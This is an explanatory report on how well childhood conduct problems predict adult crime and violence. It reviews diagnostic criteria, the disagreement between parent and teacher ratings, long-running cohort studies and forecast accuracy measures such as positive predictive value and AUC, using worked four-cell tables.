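# How well early behaviour predicts whether a person will become violent or criminal

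## Childhood conduct problems, cohort studies and the measures of a forecast

Conduct problems are a child's repeated aggression, rule-breaking, lying, stealing or destruction of property. Children who behave this way are several times more likely than other children to become violent or criminal adults, but most of them do not. Psychologists, psychiatrists and criminologists have followed thousands of children for decades to put numbers on both facts. If a teacher reports that a seven-year-old boy starts fights and hits other children with objects, for example, these studies can inform a forecast of how he will behave at thirty.

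A boy's early behaviour can give, at best, a probability that he will become violent or criminal. The size of that probability, and how far anyone should trust it, depend partly on the boy and partly on adults' choices about whom to ask about him, what to count as harm, and how to score the forecast afterwards. A forecast over twenty-three years also differs from a judgement about a present threat. If a pupil has a knife in his bag and has named a victim, the school has to act on that evidence, and statistics about seven-year-olds are barely relevant.

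### Conduct problems and conduct disorder

Researchers usually measure conduct problems on a scale. A parent, a teacher or the child rates how well each behaviour on a list describes the child, and the ratings add up to a score. Someone then has to choose the cut-off score at which a child counts as having conduct problems, because the scale itself doesn't set one.

Clinicians diagnose conduct disorder when a child shows enough of these behaviours within a set period. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists 15 behaviours in four groups: aggression toward people and animals, destruction of property, deceit or theft, and serious rule violations. According to Elia's summary in *Conduct Disorder*, a child qualifies with three of them in the past 12 months and at least one in the past six, provided the behaviour also impairs the child's life at home or at school.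 Under the criteria reprinted by the textbook publisher Macmillan in *DSM-5 Criteria for Conduct Disorder*, truancy counts only if it began before age 13, and running away overnight counts if the child did it twice, or once for a long time.

A diagnosis of conduct disorder requires at least three of 15 behaviours. These behaviours can combine in 32,768 ways, and only 121 of the combinations contain fewer than three, so 32,647 different patterns can earn the same diagnosis. *Co-occurring Mental Disorders in Transitional Aged Youth With Substance Use Disorders* gives the same figure. Two children with the diagnosis may not share a single symptom. Only seven of the 15 behaviours involve aggression, which matters for forecasting violence in particular. A child who lies, shoplifts and skips school can have conduct disorder without ever having hit anyone.

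Estimates of how common the disorder is vary widely. Elia puts it at 3 to 9% in the United States. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the prevalence of mental disorders* pooled five European studies of 15,808 children in total and found a prevalence of 1.5%, compared with an older worldwide estimate of 3.2%. The difference may come from different methods and populations, or from a real change. The share of people who meet the criteria at some time in their lives is higher, at about 12% of American males and 7% of females according to Macmillan. Nearly all estimates show the disorder to be more common in boys than in girls.

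Single behaviours are more common than the full diagnosis of conduct disorder. Kim-Cohen, Arseneault and colleagues (2005), in *Validity of DSM-IV Conduct Disorder in 4½–5-Year-Old Children*, studied 2,232 British twins and found the disorder in 6.6% of them at age five (9.9% of the boys, 3.5% of the girls). Mothers or teachers reported that 7.5% of the children started fights and 9.6% deliberately destroyed other people's property. Of the 211 five-year-olds who started fights, 88 did not meet the criteria for the diagnosis.

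### Who rates the child

Teachers and parents often disagree about the same child. *Parent-teacher discrepancies in externalizing behavior predicting social skills development in middle childhood* (Kim, Bub and Thompson, 2025) compared matching checklists of aggressive and delinquent behaviour that teachers and parents filled in for 927 American third-graders, who are about eight years old. Teachers scored 18.6% of the children above the cutoff for borderline concern and parents 11.3%, but these were mostly different children. About 4% were above the cutoff on both checklists, about 14% only on the teacher's, and about 7% only on the parent's.

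When a teacher in that sample was worried about a child, the parents were worried too in only about one case in five. The share of children identified therefore depends heavily on how researchers combine the reports. It is 4% if both adults must agree and 25% if either one's report is enough. Kim-Cohen and colleagues used a lenient rule, counting a symptom if either the mother or the teacher reported it, which is one reason their rate of 6.6% is well above the European figure.

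This pattern holds across many samples. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* reports that across 341 studies from 1989 to 2014, the average correlation between two people's ratings of the same child's outward behaviour was 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Raters who see the child in the same setting, such as a mother and a father, agree more. For parents and teachers, All, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Children's Cognitive Abilities Moderate Parent/Teacher Agreement on Internalizing and Externalizing Psychopathology*, cite meta-analyses that found a correlation between 0.21 and 0.28.

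Parents and teachers may agree so little because the child behaves differently at home and at school, in which case both are right. They may also perceive or explain the same behaviour differently because of their own stress, their expectations or the child's background. Both explanations could be true. A study by All and colleagues tested the first explanation on 853 children aged 8 to 12. The researchers reasoned that children who struggle with schoolwork would act up more in class, so teachers would report more trouble than parents. Agreement was indeed weaker for children with lower IQ and reading scores, but their parents reported more trouble than their teachers did. The researchers think this result fits differences in what adults know or perceive better than differences in behaviour. However, half of the children had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so the pattern may not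 hold in an ordinary classroom.

In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, children about whom only one adult was concerned were more often non-White and from poorer families than children about whom neither adult was concerned. One possible reason is that schools set their standards of behaviour without consulting those families.

The adults' ratings are still useful because they reflected real behaviour, though each adult saw only part of it. Kim-Cohen and colleagues also questioned the five-year-olds themselves, using puppets, and had observers rate them during a competitive card game. Children with the diagnosis reported more hitting, stealing and breaking things, and their total scores were about half a standard deviation higher than other children's. The observers also rated them as more disruptive.

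### Following children forward

To learn what becomes of such children, researchers run prospective cohort studies, in which they choose a group of people, measure them and then follow everyone over time. The British twin study did this over a short period. Kim-Cohen and colleagues started from a register of twins born in England and Wales in 1994 and 1995. They visited 1,116 families when the twins were five, interviewed the mothers and posted questionnaires to the teachers. They had recruited extra mothers who had their first child at 20 or younger, so that the sample would include enough children with serious problems, and they later weighted the results to match British families in general. They collected data on 98% of the families again 18 to 24 months later.

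Nobody at the first visit knew how any child would turn out, and the children who were doing well stayed in the count. That is the strength of the design. Of the 189 children with conduct disorder at five, 83 had no symptoms of it at seven, or 49% after weighting. (They still had more trouble with behaviour and schoolwork than children who had never had the diagnosis.)

If a researcher instead went to a prison and asked violent men about their childhoods, many would describe fighting, stealing and truancy. But the researcher would miss the boys who started out the same way and never went to prison. The researcher could therefore work out what share of the prisoners had been troubled boys, but not what share of troubled boys end up in prison, which is what the teacher wants to know. A man of thirty with a conviction may well also remember his childhood as a story that leads up to it, and the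 interviewer would have no record from the time to check his account against.

*Predicting Violent Behavior and Classifying Violent Offenders* (Chaiken, Chaiken and Rhodes, 1994) reserves the word "prediction" for research that has information about the same people's behaviour at two or more points in time. It calls sorting people by their present behaviour classification, even if the developers of the method expect the groups to behave differently later.

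Four long-running cohorts supply much of the evidence on children with conduct problems:

- In Dunedin, New Zealand, researchers have followed about 1,000 people born in the city in 1972 and 1973.
- The Christchurch study, also in New Zealand, began with 1,265 babies born there in 1977.
- The Pittsburgh Youth Study, which Hoge, Vincent and Guy (2013), in *Prediction and Risk/Needs Assessment*, name among the especially valuable long-term studies, began in 1987 with about 1,500 boys from the city's public schools.
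- Fast Track is a cohort and an experiment in one: in the early 1990s its researchers picked out 891 high-risk kindergarten children at four American sites and offered a ten-year prevention programme to those in a randomly chosen set of schools.

Cohort studies also have weaknesses. People drop out, and measures that suit a child of seven do not suit an adult. Chaiken and colleagues point out two subtler problems. If a man spends three years in prison for burglary, moves away or dies, researchers have less time in which they could observe any violence, and many studies fail to adjust for this. Courts, hospitals and social workers also intervene when they think someone is dangerous. If they prevent the violence, a correct prediction appears in the data as a false positive.

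### What counts as harm at thirty

Researchers measure whether someone became violent or criminal in several ways. Some use the violence that people admit to in interviews or questionnaires. Others use arrests or convictions. An arrest means the police suspected someone of an offence, and a conviction means a court found them guilty of one. Researchers may count all convictions, only violent ones, or only homicides. Others use an adult diagnosis, usually antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of violating other people's rights. That diagnosis requires conduct disorder before age 15, so its link with the childhood condition is partly a matter of definition.

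The choice of how to measure violence changes the base rate, the share of a population in which the predicted outcome occurs. Chaiken and colleagues summarise a study by the criminologist David Farrington of 411 London males from age 8 to age 32. At 32, 140 of them, about a third, admitted to having been in a fight in the previous five years. In their teens, 119 had reported being violent. Yet courts had convicted only 50 of them, about 12%, of a violent crime between the ages of 10 and 32. A forecast that one of these boys would be violent would therefore have been right far more often if judged by admitted fights at 32 than by convictions.

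How common violence appears to be depends as much on how serious an act must be to count as on who records it. In a 1976 American survey described by Chaiken and colleagues, 75% of parents said they had struck their child at least once, but only 3% reported kicking, biting or punching the child every year. Homicide is rarer still, even among people with a criminal record. Of 1,711 offenders followed for five years after release from federal prison, 7.7% were arrested for assault and 1.8% for homicide. The share of seven-year-olds who will ever kill anyone is far below 1.8%.

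Self-reports and official records are inaccurate in different ways. Some people hide their violence from interviewers, and others invent or exaggerate it. Official records omit assaults that victims never report, and Chaiken and colleagues point out that many people who have committed several violent offences are therefore unknown to the police. They add that some offenders are careless or don't bother to conceal their crimes, and because the police catch them nearly every time, their records make them look like unusually active criminals.

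Arrests and convictions are partly a record of police work. Two young men who get into the same number of fights will have different records if officers patrol one man's street every night and seldom visit the other's, and an algorithm trained on arrest data will reproduce that difference. Violence can also lead to hospital readmission rather than arrest. In one American study of 239 men who had been inpatients at a mental health centre, about 60% of the later incidents that researchers counted as violent had led to readmission to the centre. A study that relied on arrests alone would have missed most of the violence.

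No single outcome is the right one to measure. Self-reports reflect behaviour more closely, while convictions are easier to check and usually involve more serious acts. Readers can reasonably expect anyone who reports a forecast to name its outcome and not to present a figure for arrests as a figure for violence.

### Reading a forecast off four cells

Once the outcome is defined, a yes-or-no forecast has four possible results. In the example below, a screening procedure flags some of 1,000 children as high risk at age seven, and some of the 1,000 have a violent conviction by age thirty. The numbers are invented, but the base rate of 10% is close to the 12% in London.

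| | Violent conviction by 30 | No violent conviction by 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 7 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Not flagged at 7 | 50 | 810 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Most of the usual accuracy measures are calculated by dividing one cell of the table of predictions and outcomes by one of its totals. The definitions of sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value used here match those in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, 2013).

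| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all children who have the outcome | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Sensitivity | share of those with the outcome whom the forecast had flagged | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Specificity | share of those without the outcome whom it had left unflagged | 810 / 900 | 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of those without the outcome whom it had flagged | 90 / 900 | 10% |
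| Positive predictive value | share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome | 50 / 140 | 36% |
| False-alarm share | share of flagged children who never have it | 90 / 140 | 64% |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the forecast was right about adults whose outcomes are already known. Teachers and parents have to judge a child whose outcome is still unknown, so they need the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome. In this example, 36% of the flagged children later have a violent conviction, compared with about 6% of the others (50 of 860). The flagged children are six times as likely to have one, but nearly two-thirds of them never do. If the outcome were rarer, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce an even larger share of false alarms among the flagged children.

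The share of all forecasts that prove correct is of little use here. It is 86% in the example (50 plus 810 out of 1,000), but a forecaster who flagged nobody would score 90%.

The numbers in the four cells also depend on the cut-off. A lower cut-off would flag more of the 100 children with a later conviction, but also more of the 900 without one. Whether it is worse to miss a child who is later convicted or to flag one who is not depends on what happens to flagged children.

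Many forecasts give a graded score instead of a flag. A risk instrument is a fixed procedure, either a checklist or an algorithm, that turns facts about a person into a risk score or category. Researchers most often judge one by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC can also be calculated for a simple flag, using the four cells. If one child is drawn at random from the 100 with the outcome and another from the 900 without it, the chance that the forecast flagged only the first is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The chance that it flagged only the second is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. In the remaining half of the draws, the two children have the same label. By convention a tie counts as half a success, which adds 0.25 to the 0.45 and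 gives an AUC of 0.70.

Singh's main criticism of his field is that researchers rely on the AUC and neglect calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated instrument gives a group of people a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the outcome. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an assessor told the parents of every flagged child in the example that the risk was 80%, when the true figure is 36%, the children's ranking and the AUC of 0.70 would not change.

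Researchers disagree about which measures deserve most weight. Positive predictive value changes with the base rate, so a figure from a prison does not apply to a school. Singh reports a 1994 argument that sensitivity, specificity and the AUC therefore describe an instrument better. He responds that the two kinds of measure serve different purposes, and that sensitivity and specificity are less stable than people suppose because they also tend to shift with the base rate.

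Writers on violence use "false-positive rate" for two different quantities, which has caused confusion. Singh uses it for one minus specificity, which is 10% in the example. Others use it for the share of flagged people who turn out harmless, which is 64% in the example. *Note on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions* (Hart, Webster and Menzies, 1993) found that two major reviews had calculated their false-positive figures in these incompatible ways, and urged researchers to state which quantity they meant and to publish the raw four-cell table.

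Chaiken and colleagues reproduce a study of 98 patients released from hospitals for the criminally insane, in which two definitions of the false-positive rate give very different figures. The forecast classed 36 patients as dangerous, and 25 of them were not violent afterwards. The published false-positive rate of 0.70 is 25 out of 36, rounded up. But 84 of the 98 patients were not violent, and dividing 25 by 84 gives a rate of 0.30. From here on, this report uses "false-positive rate" for the share of people without the later outcome whom the forecast had flagged, and "false-alarm share" for the share of flagged people who never have the outcome, whatever term the original study used.

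## Looking back from adults and forward from children

Almost all adults with a long history of serious antisocial behaviour were already in trouble as children, but most children in similar trouble do not become such adults. Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, documented both facts in follow-up studies that she published from the 1950s onward. *Antisocial children grown up* (2009) calls them "an apparent paradox", and much of the disagreement about what early behaviour predicts comes from people who know only one of them.

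### The children of the St. Louis clinic

The first study began when a psychiatrist, Pat O'Neal, learned that a hospital was about to burn the old files of the St. Louis Child Guidance Clinic. Robins recalled in an *Oral History Interview* with Constantino (2006) that the clinic's staff had filled in a 26-page form on every child, and that in the 1920s they still wrote down facts rather than theories. Robins and O'Neal kept the files of white children with an IQ of at least 80 who had come to the clinic between 1924 and 1929. They left out Black children because the clinic had seen very few, and children with lower scores because agencies had sent them only for testing.

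That left 524 patients. They were 13 years old on average at the clinic, and nearly three-quarters were boys, most of them sent by the juvenile court, according to a 2015 review by the psychiatrist Donald Black. Robins found 100 controls by spinning through microfilm of the city's school records, stopping at random, and keeping each child who matched a patient in age and neighbourhood.

Thirty years later the researchers found almost everyone. They also had police, military, welfare and credit records. When a record showed something embarrassing, the person had usually admitted it without knowing that the interviewer could check, even though colleagues had warned the researchers that nobody would talk or that people would lie.

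*Parental Deviance and the Genesis of Sociopathic Personality*, an early report on the follow-up, gives the main result. By their thirties, forties or early fifties, 20% of the former patients had met the criteria for "sociopathic personality", the older name for antisocial personality disorder, compared with 2% of the controls. (Black's count of 94 patients comes to 18%.)

The 20% covers all the patients, including those who had come to the clinic with nervous complaints. *Why Young People Become Antisocial*, Yahraes's summary of Robins's work for the National Institute of Mental Health, reports that the share was a quarter among children referred for antisocial behaviour. Even among the most antisocial children it was less than half. Yet every adult with the diagnosis had shown marked antisocial behaviour before 18.

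Many of the other three-quarters also had problems as adults. Only 16% of the children referred for antisocial behaviour recovered by 18 and stayed free of psychiatric problems until 40, whereas 60% of the controls were well. Some of the rest became alcoholics or drug addicts, and some developed psychoses. In the interview Robins said about half of the antisocial children had "really bad outcomes", by which she meant little schooling, unsteady work, several marriages or arrests. A child referred for antisocial behaviour therefore had about a 25% or a 50% chance of a bad outcome, depending on which outcome is counted.

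Robins also found that the number of different kinds of problem behaviour was a better predictor than any single behaviour. Running away from home appeared to be the best individual predictor, but few children ran away, and those who did had usually done everything else on the list as well. Fighting alone was a weak predictor. *The Relation of Childhood Behavior Problems to Adult Psychiatric Status*, a preliminary report on the first 150 people interviewed, lists fighting and tantrums among the typical childhood problems of patients who were psychiatrically well as adults, while the future sociopaths were mainly the juvenile delinquents.

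### Do the results hold outside a clinic?

Robins worried that children sent to a clinic by a court might be a special case, so she picked a second group from the elementary school records of Black boys in St. Louis and followed more than 200 of them into their thirties. The same childhood behaviours predicted trouble in adulthood in this group too.

*Sturdy childhood predictors of adult antisocial behaviour* (Robins, 1978) compared four groups of American males: one white, one Black and two that matched the racial mix of the population. The groups had grown up in different periods and regions, and researchers had measured their childhood and adult behaviour in different ways. Several results held up despite these differences. Robins wrote that adult antisocial behaviour "virtually requires" childhood antisocial behaviour, but that most antisocial children do not become antisocial adults.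 The variety of a child's misbehaviour predicted adult antisocial behaviour better than any one kind did, and the child's own behaviour predicted it better than family background or social class.

Agreement across four such different samples is better evidence than any one of them could give, though all four were American and male.

### Two percentages from the same thirty boys

An example with invented numbers shows how both of Robins's statements can be true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 boys have serious conduct problems. Thirty of these 100 become seriously antisocial adults, and so do five of the other 900.

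| | Seriously antisocial adult | Not seriously antisocial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious conduct problems as a boy | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No serious conduct problems | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

A study that starts with the 35 antisocial adults and looks back at their childhoods finds that 30 of them (86%) had conduct problems. A study that starts with the 100 boys with conduct problems and follows them into adulthood finds that 30 of them (30%) become antisocial. The percentages differ because the same 30 people are a share of two different groups. The 86% is the sensitivity of childhood conduct problems as a warning sign, and the 30% is their positive predictive value.

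The ratio between the two figures depends only on how common the childhood problem is compared with the adult one. Here the childhood problem is almost three times as common (100 boys against 35 men), so the backward percentage is almost three times the forward one. Even if adult antisocial behaviour did require a childhood history, so that all 35 antisocial men had been among the 100 difficult boys, only 35% of those boys would have become antisocial men.

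The childhood problems are still informative. In the example, they raise a boy's risk from about 0.6% to 30%, a far larger multiple than real cohorts show.

### Why the backward view persuades

A prison psychiatrist in this imaginary town, like a researcher who interviews only prisoners, meets the 35 men but not the 70 boys who had the same start and became electricians or bus drivers. After a few years, the psychiatrist can hardly help feeling that a boyhood of stealing and fights leads to prison. Police officers are in a similar position, because the difficult boys they get to know as adults are the ones who keep offending.

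The psychiatrist's error comes from seeing only a selected group of people, so better memories or more honest answers would not fix it. Robins's subjects were mostly candid, and their childhood records matched what they said.

Professionals can be hard to persuade when research contradicts this kind of experience. When Robins presented her work at a school of social work, her host told her that it had not been his experience, "so it's just not true". She also said that child psychiatrists avoided treating antisocial children because they thought them hopeless. Her figures did not justify that view, since three-quarters of the children referred for antisocial behaviour never met the criteria for the adult diagnosis, and those who did poorly in other ways arguably needed treatment most.

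Journalists who reconstruct an attacker's life start from one person, chosen because of what he did. They find a former teacher who remembers that he threw a chair at nine, and a neighbour who always thought him strange. These details may all be accurate, but to learn whether throwing a chair at nine predicts violence, a reporter would have to trace the other children who threw chairs, whom news stories rarely cover. An official inquiry makes the same mistake if it lists the "missed warning signs" in an attacker's childhood without asking how many harmless adults showed the same signs as children.

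Knowing how a person turned out also changes how people read the record of their childhood. As a young woman, Robins worked at a summer camp for disturbed children, where the notes on one boy of about 11 described him as very sick because of his violent fantasies. He wanted to become a lion tamer, and when Robins talked to him, she found out that his uncle was one in a circus. If the boy had hurt someone fifteen years later, the notes would have seemed to predict it.

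Reconstructing an attacker's history can still uncover useful information about the days or weeks before the attack, such as a threat that a friend heard and did not report. But this is evidence of danger at the time, and it has little to do with what the attacker was like as a child.

### Does adult antisocial behaviour require a childhood history?

The diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder now requires conduct disorder before age 15, so every adult who meets the full criteria has a childhood history by definition. Robins reported the link as a finding, and according to Black, her work then influenced the criteria in the third edition of the American diagnostic manual. Because of this requirement, a man who starts to lie, steal and assault people at 28 cannot have the disorder, and no study that relies on the full diagnosis can test whether people like him exist. Black reports that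 some antisocial adults do meet the adult criteria without the childhood history, and that they tend to have milder problems.

The clinic study was also a weak test of this claim because its sample had many troubled children and few ordinary ones, which exaggerates the backward figure. Suppose a researcher in the imaginary town followed the 100 difficult boys but only 100 of the other 900. About 30 of the difficult boys would become antisocial, but on average fewer than one of the others would. The researcher would report that 98% of antisocial men had been difficult boys, when the true figure for the town is 86%. The forward figure would still be 30%. Robins had 524 patients and 100 controls, so her evidence on how antisocial children turn out is stronger than her evidence that no other children turn out that way.

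Criminal records show a different pattern from the diagnosis. *The onset of adult offending* (2002) found that in earlier studies of official records, an average of 50% of adult offenders had started at 18 or later. In a cohort from Queensland, Australia, half of all offenders began between 18 and 25, though *Examining adult onset offending* (2020) notes that most of these late starters had only one or two fairly minor offences on record. In *Adult-onset offending*, a self-report study of 739 Britons aged 18 to 25, 16% said they had first offended after turning 18.

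Many people still behave like teenagers at 19, so 18 is a low cutoff for a late start in crime. Carlsson and Sivertsson (2021), in *Age, Gender, and Crime in a Stockholm Birth Cohort to Age 64*, used 25. They traced 14,608 people born in 1953 through crime records and child welfare files, which included complaints from schools, parents, neighbours and shopkeepers. Among people who ever had a criminal record, 23% of the men and 38% of the women first got one at 25 or later and had no child welfare record of crime, drug or alcohol misuse, or problems adapting.

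These late starters averaged just over two recorded crimes each, most often traffic offences, and most had only one conviction. But some committed violent offences. The men among them committed 13% of the recorded violent offences by men aged 25 and over, and the women committed 32% of those by women in that age group.

However, children with no record of problems may still have had them. The child welfare records covered only children living in the city of Stockholm, while the cohort came from the whole metropolitan area, so the researchers may have missed serious problems among some suburban children. Carlsson and Sivertsson also point to the Dunedin cohort, whose members reported their own behaviour as they grew up. Most of the men in that cohort who were first convicted as adults had already been antisocial or delinquent when young.

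Whether that rescues the claim depends on how much misbehaviour counts as a childhood history. If one stolen chocolate bar is enough, nearly every adult offender has a history, but so does nearly everyone else, so having one doesn't distinguish offenders from other people. Minor delinquency is so common that even people who never get a criminal record tend to report some. Under a stricter standard, many adult offenders have no history. Carlsson and Sivertsson cite an analysis of the London cohort that classed two-thirds of the men first convicted at 21 or later as true late starters, because their earlier offences had been too minor or too infrequent to lead to a conviction in practice.

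Robins told Constantino that white boys in her studies who had not been antisocial were almost never arrested as adults, while about half of the antisocial ones were. Among the Black boys, nearly all of the antisocial ones were arrested as adults, and so were quite a few who had never been antisocial. She attributed the difference largely to prejudice in whom the police arrest. If she was right, some people who seem from arrest data to have turned criminal without warning had not changed their behaviour.

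Robins's claim is therefore roughly right about severe, lasting antisocial behaviour but wrong about crime in general. If the adult outcome in the imaginary town were any conviction, many more than five of the 900 ordinary boys would have it. If 45 of them did, along with the same 30 difficult boys, the share of men with the outcome who had been difficult boys would fall from 86% to 40%. The share of difficult boys who went on to have the outcome would stay at 30%.

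### How many children with conduct disorder develop the adult disorder

Black estimates that 40% of boys and 25% of girls with conduct disorder go on to develop antisocial personality disorder, so most children with conduct disorder never do.

These figures are close to what Robins found in children born before the First World War or soon after it, but the comparison is loose. Her clinic children did not have to meet today's criteria for conduct disorder, and "sociopathic personality" was not quite today's adult diagnosis. The percentage also depends on how severe the children's problems are initially. A study that recruits from juvenile courts should find a higher percentage than one that screens a whole school district and diagnoses every child who has three symptoms.

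The adult disorder is not always permanent either. Robins's team interviewed 82 of the 94 former patients who had received the diagnosis. By then they were in their thirties and forties, and 12% no longer showed any antisocial behaviour. Another 27% had improved, and the remaining 61% were no better or had got worse.

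## How much early conduct problems raise the risk of adult crime and violence

Much of Robins's evidence came from children whom a court or school had sent to a clinic. Later researchers followed whole school populations and birth cohorts, which include many children with conduct problems who never see a psychiatrist. In these groups, the worst-behaved children were roughly two to eight times as likely as the best-behaved to commit crimes later. About 7% to 43% of the worst-behaved children did so, depending on how researchers defined that group, which crimes they counted and how long they followed the children.

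### From the classroom to the court record

The highest of these rates comes from Quebec. In *Childhood Hyperactivity, Physical Aggression and Criminality*, Pingault, Côté and colleagues (2013) followed 2,741 children who attended kindergarten in French-speaking public schools between 1986 and 1988. Every year from age 6 to 12, each child's mother and current teacher rated how often the child fought, bullied, kicked, bit or hit others. The researchers grouped the children into four groups by the pattern of their ratings over the seven years, and searched court records up to age 25 for criminal charges, whether or not they led to a conviction.

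| Physical aggression, ages 6 to 12 | Share of the children | Criminal charge by 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55.5% | 6.9% |
| High according to the mother only | 21.9% | 15.2% |
| High at first, then declining | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| High according to both mother and teachers | 9.5% | 43.4% |

The most aggressive group had about 260 children, of whom around 113 later faced a charge and 147 did not. Predicting that every child in this group would face any criminal charge would therefore have been wrong more often than right, even though a mother and a series of different teachers had agreed for years that each child was unusually aggressive. It would also have missed the 72% of people with a charge who came from the other three groups.

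About a quarter of the sample were disruptive kindergartners whom the researchers had deliberately added, so an ordinary school intake would probably have fewer charges overall. Leaving out these extra children did not change the main results. Asking teachers as well as mothers helped identify the children at higher risk. In the table, the rate was 15% for children who worried only their mothers and 43% for those who worried both their mothers and their teachers.

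British researchers used a broader definition of conduct problems and found a lower rate. In *From Childhood Conduct Problems to Poor Functioning at Age 18 Years*, Wertz, Agnew-Blais and colleagues (2018) followed up the 2,232 twins whom Kim-Cohen and colleagues had assessed at age 5. They counted a child as having severe conduct problems if the mother or a teacher reported at least five symptoms of conduct disorder at age 5, 7 or 10. By this definition, 307 children (14.5%) had severe problems. According to police records up to age 19, these children were 3.6 times as likely as the others to have a conviction or a caution (a formal police warning). Since 10.2% of the whole cohort had one, this implies that a little over a quarter of the children with severe problems did, compared with about 7% of the rest.

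Nearly all such studies come from rich countries. *Childhood Behavioural Problems and Adverse Outcomes in Early Adulthood* (Hammerton, Murray and colleagues, 2019) compared 3,939 people from Pelotas, a city in southern Brazil, with 5,079 from the Bristol area in England. Parents rated the children's behaviour at 11, and at 22 or 24 the participants answered a questionnaire about crimes they had committed in the past year. Compared with children who had few problems, those with conduct problems at 11 were 1.9 times as likely to report a crime in Pelotas and 2.75 times as likely in Bristol. The margins of error overlap, so the link may be equally strong in both places. Only 10% of all participants in Pelotas and 13% in Bristol reported a crime, so even with these ratios, most of the children with conduct problems must have reported none. The Bristol figures need some caution because only 29%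 of the original cohort took part at 24, and troubled people are often the first to drop out.

### Large ratios and small rates

A relative risk is one group's rate divided by another's, so if the second rate is tiny, the first can be many times larger and still be small. The largest of the cohorts shows this. Lichtenstein, Cederlöf and colleagues (2019), in *Associations between conduct problems in childhood and adverse outcomes in emerging adulthood*, asked the parents of 18,649 Swedish twins about eight symptoms of defiance and conduct disorder when the children were 9 or 12. They then checked national registers to see which twins had been suspected or convicted of a violent crime.

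| Symptoms at 9 or 12 | Boys with a violent crime on record | Girls with a violent crime on record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| 5 to 8 | 15.9% | 7.2% |

Girls with five or more symptoms were 3.7 times as likely as girls with none to have a violent crime on record, but 141 of the about 152 girls in that group (93%) had no such record. Boys with five or more symptoms were 2.8 times as likely as boys with none to have a violent crime on record, and 84% of them had none.

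In the same table, 337 of the 601 boys with a violent crime on record had shown no symptoms, and only 47 had shown five or more. Boys without symptoms had a low rate of violent crime, but there were about 6,000 of them, so they made up more than half of the violent offenders.

These rates will rise as the twins get older. The median follow-up was 9.2 years, so many of them had barely reached adulthood and some were still in their early teens. The forecast was also based on a single phone interview with a parent, and five of the eight symptoms it covered concerned defiance rather than conduct disorder. Parents with a criminal conviction were less likely to agree to the interview. These limitations probably make the Swedish link look weaker than the one in Quebec, where each child's aggression was rated up to fourteen times.

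A ratio also depends on the comparison group. In Quebec, 43% of the most aggressive children had a charge. That was 3 times the average for the whole sample, 3.7 times the rate among all the other children (11.6%), and 6.3 times the rate in the low group. Pingault and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 7.7, which compares how quickly the two groups acquire a first charge. A newspaper could fairly report any of these four numbers.

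The best-known ratios come from Christchurch. Fergusson, Horwood and Ridder (2005), in *Show me the child at seven*, combined reports from parents and teachers when the children were 7, 8 and 9. They compared the most disturbed 5% of the cohort with the least disturbed 50%, an especially sharp contrast because it leaves out the 45% in between. By age 25, the most disturbed group had rates of crime, substance dependence, mental health problems and relationship problems between 1.5 and 19 times those of the least disturbed group.

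*The chance of a lifetime* (2009), a British policy paper from the Sainsbury Centre for Mental Health that argues for parenting programmes, reports that children in the same cohort with conduct disorder at 7 to 9 were 70 times as likely to go to prison by 25 as those with no conduct problems. Fergusson and colleagues' highest ratio, 19, may be lower because they adjusted for family background. But a ratio as large as 70 can also change greatly with one more prisoner. In a cohort of 1,000, for example, the ratio would be 70 if one of the 500 best-behaved children (0.2%) and seven of the 50 worst-behaved (14%) went to prison. If a second well-behaved child went to prison, the ratio would drop to 35, though the risk for the worst-behaved children would still be 14%.

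When an outcome is common, the risk ratio can't be very large. The Sainsbury Centre cites a Home Office study in which 33% of men born in 1953 had a conviction before they were 46. Even if every boy in a badly behaved group were later convicted, the group's rate would be only about three times that. Very large ratios therefore tend to occur with rare outcomes such as prison, and they are not evidence that childhood behaviour predicts those outcomes more reliably.

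### A few people with half the convictions

Some researchers ask instead how much of all crime the troubled children account for. In *The high societal costs of childhood conduct problems*, Rivenbark, Odgers and colleagues (2018) linked the 1,037 members of the Dunedin cohort to government and medical records up to age 38. One group, 9.0% of the cohort, had conduct problems that began in childhood and persisted. It accounted for 53.3% of all the convictions, along with 24.7% of the months on welfare benefits and 15.7% of the visits to emergency departments. Half of its members were heavy users of criminal justice, health and welfare services all at once, compared with 11.3% of people who had few conduct problems as children. (The published odds ratio for this is 7.27, although 50% is only 4.4 times 11.3%. Odds ratios run higher than ratios of rates when the outcome is common.)

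This is strong evidence that a small group of people costs the public a great deal, but it is not a forecast from childhood. The researchers formed their groups from behaviour between ages 7 and 26, so nobody could have identified the same people in primary school. A boy who was wild at seven and calm by fifteen belongs to a different group. The 9% therefore excluded many children whose early behaviour would have wrongly suggested later crime, even before convictions were counted.

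The Quebec study comes closer to a fair test because its ratings ended at age 12. The most aggressive 9.5% of the children later received 45.9% of all criminal charges and 57.4% of violent charges. Charges were nearly as concentrated as in Dunedin because a few members of this group received a great many each, while more than half were never charged. Preventing those few criminal careers would greatly reduce a city's crime, but the ratings at age 12 did not show which of the 260 children in the group would have them.

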